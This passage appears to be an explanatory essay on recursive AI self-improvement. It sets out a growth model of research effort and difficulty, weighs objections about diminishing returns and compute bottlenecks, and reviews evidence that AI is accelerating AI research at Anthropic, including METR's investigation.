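Sotala was more cautious, saying the pace would depend on hardware growth and on how easy digital minds are to modify. A simple model shows how much the pace depends on such conditions.

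### The mathematics of self-improvement

Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *L* the amount of research effort. One way to measure *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. A standard model from the economics of innovation then gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The growth rate is a proportion, such as 50% a year, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves.

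If a fixed number of people do the research, progress slows whenever β is positive. But suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good provides twice the research effort on the same chips. Then *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and if it is −0.2, about 15% more. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

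| λ − β | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 years | 0.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

When λ − β is 0.1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years. No real system could do that, so the model must break down at some point. When λ − β is −0.2, there is no explosion, but the software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 20 years.

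### What researchers know about the exponents

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent alone. When progress is steady, research effort grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Dividing the growth rate of *A* by that of *L* therefore gives λ/β. A ratio above 1 means progress would accelerate once AI did the research.

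*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough estimate for AI, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which combines staff and computing, both triple every year. The ratio of the two growth rates is then 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

Other estimates they cite for the growth of algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. With the same growth in research effort, those figures imply ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1. The data can't yet show whether the ratio for AI research is above or below the threshold.

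Other fields differ even more. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and estimated β at about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips, so experience in one field is a poor guide to another.

### The objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find, so a long run of accelerating progress is unlikely. He cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

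Chips are an awkward example for him. Over those four decades, research effort doubled only about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. The example shows that β is above zero, but growth can accelerate as long as λ is larger than β.

Thorstad's stronger argument is that intelligence may grow more slowly than the things that produce it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength. Language models show a similar pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's training compute or its algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so exponential growth in either raises the score only linearly. It is hard to say how much this matters, because a point on the index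 has no fixed practical value, and a few points might separate a useful research assistant from a system that can replace the researcher.

Easy improvements can also run out. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, overall efficiency would only double. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing instead of time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

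*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help people pick apples but take only the low-hanging fruit. A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible offers some evidence for this. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and each further 1% improvement took a person roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave six models up to $10,000 to improve on one of the latest records, and they made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for an improvement of about 4%. But the agents started after people had found most of the easy improvements, so they might have done better on a newer problem.

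### Experiments that need scarce chips

Testing ideas in AI research requires chips, which is why experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

In the growth model, a fixed supply of computing for experiments could determine whether progress accelerates or slows. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so λ − β is 0.1 and progress accelerates. Now suppose that, because computing for experiments stays fixed, doubling the AI researchers raises effective research effort by only 41%, a factor of √2. This halves the exponent on AI labour to 0.3, so the difference becomes −0.2 and progress slows.

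The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ones, test ideas on small models and stop failing runs early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But a technique that works on a small model may not work on a large one, so some experiments may have to grow as the leading models do.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to settle whether extra researchers can substitute for extra computing. They found that researchers substitute well assuming experiments can stay small, but hardly at all assuming experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

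Better algorithms may also need more computing to be of any use. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is the model's capability and *T* its training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more computing every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

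A company can use the money it earns from better AI to buy more chips, which eases the compute bottleneck. But this takes longer than rewriting software, since a gigawatt data center takes at least a year to build.

### Hutter's question about what would explode

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) what an intelligence explosion would consist of. Extra computing power might only bring faster or more numerous minds. If a society of digital minds and its whole virtual world ran a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants would notice no difference, while outsiders would see far more activity but might not understand it.

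Intelligence may also have an upper limit. Nobody can improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses, however powerful their computer. Hutter's theory describes an ideal agent that does as well as possible across all environments a computer could simulate, but it would need unlimited computing power, so real systems could only approach it.

Forecasters can accept most of this. If AI did a century of medical research in a year, patients would benefit whether it was cleverer than human researchers or only faster. A ceiling on intelligence might also be far above the human level. But to address Hutter's question, forecasters must say what they expect to grow, because the quality *A* in the growth model, the number of points on an index and the value of the work can grow at different rates.

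Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad abilities. AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities, so AI research could accelerate while most of the economy saw little change.

### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

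In the growth model, AI does all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked how much each extra ECI point raises research productivity. If λ/β is 1, progress becomes self-sustaining when each point raises productivity by at least 15%. At 15%, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, worth about 4.5 points, roughly doubles research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point, compounded. Anthropic's engineers had said that Claude made them about four times as productive, up from almost no benefit in early 2025, and the company's models had gained about 16 points over that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, which would make the true figure lower, but they also think it has been rising.

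The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Direct trials show which parts of research AI still does badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had trouble choosing what to test and recognising when an approach had failed. Neither spent even half its budget, so lack of money wasn't the problem. Two papers are a very small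 sample, and the reviewers may have been harder to satisfy because they had answered the same questions in their own way.

Anthropic's tests of judgement are more favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. In September Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure its share of the progress. By Amdahl's law, completely automating 26% of the work would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast, though Claude also helps with the rest.

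According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. The company was less sure of this than before because its most capable models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its tests.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

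METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On METR's central figures, AI alone made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.18 without AI. This calculation leaves out the help that AI already gave before October 2025. METR also said that it wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace three times the old one, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution slightly above a doubling.

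Individual productivity at Anthropic seems to have risen much more than the company's progress. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight. Even if they were accurate, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments, reviews and decisions.

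METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. The index may also exaggerate real improvement, since it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.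 The timing is a reason for caution, since investors may like the idea of a company whose product improves itself. But METR accepts no money from AI companies, only access to their models, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusions about the risks of automated research.

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. So far it is a company whose staff use AI. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. The growth model can still hold without such a system, as long as better AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvement.

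### From a faster pace to a forecast

A doubled pace doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. If a new tool doubled research effort once, progress would speed up immediately and then slow again as the remaining problems got harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model, and adds that progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. A direct test would be to hold staff and chips constant and see whether progress still sped up, but no company has a reason to do that while its rivals are growing.

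*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys experiments in which smaller AI systems revise their own programs or training. Some systems retained useful changes, and a few got better at making further ones, but none of the experiments demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

Forecasters have nonetheless revised their expectations upwards. In August 2025 METR asked how likely it was that effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with a strong forecasting record. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. He says that fully automated AI research is less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and quotes another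 writer who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Those extrapolations hold only if the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first. The rejected papers are evidence against this, because the agents failed at the judgement that people would hand over last.

Chalmers's conclusion also holds only if nothing intervenes, and he named deliberate prevention as one possible obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of the year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If experiments do need scarce chips, such interventions could slow AI research even after AI takes over most of the work.
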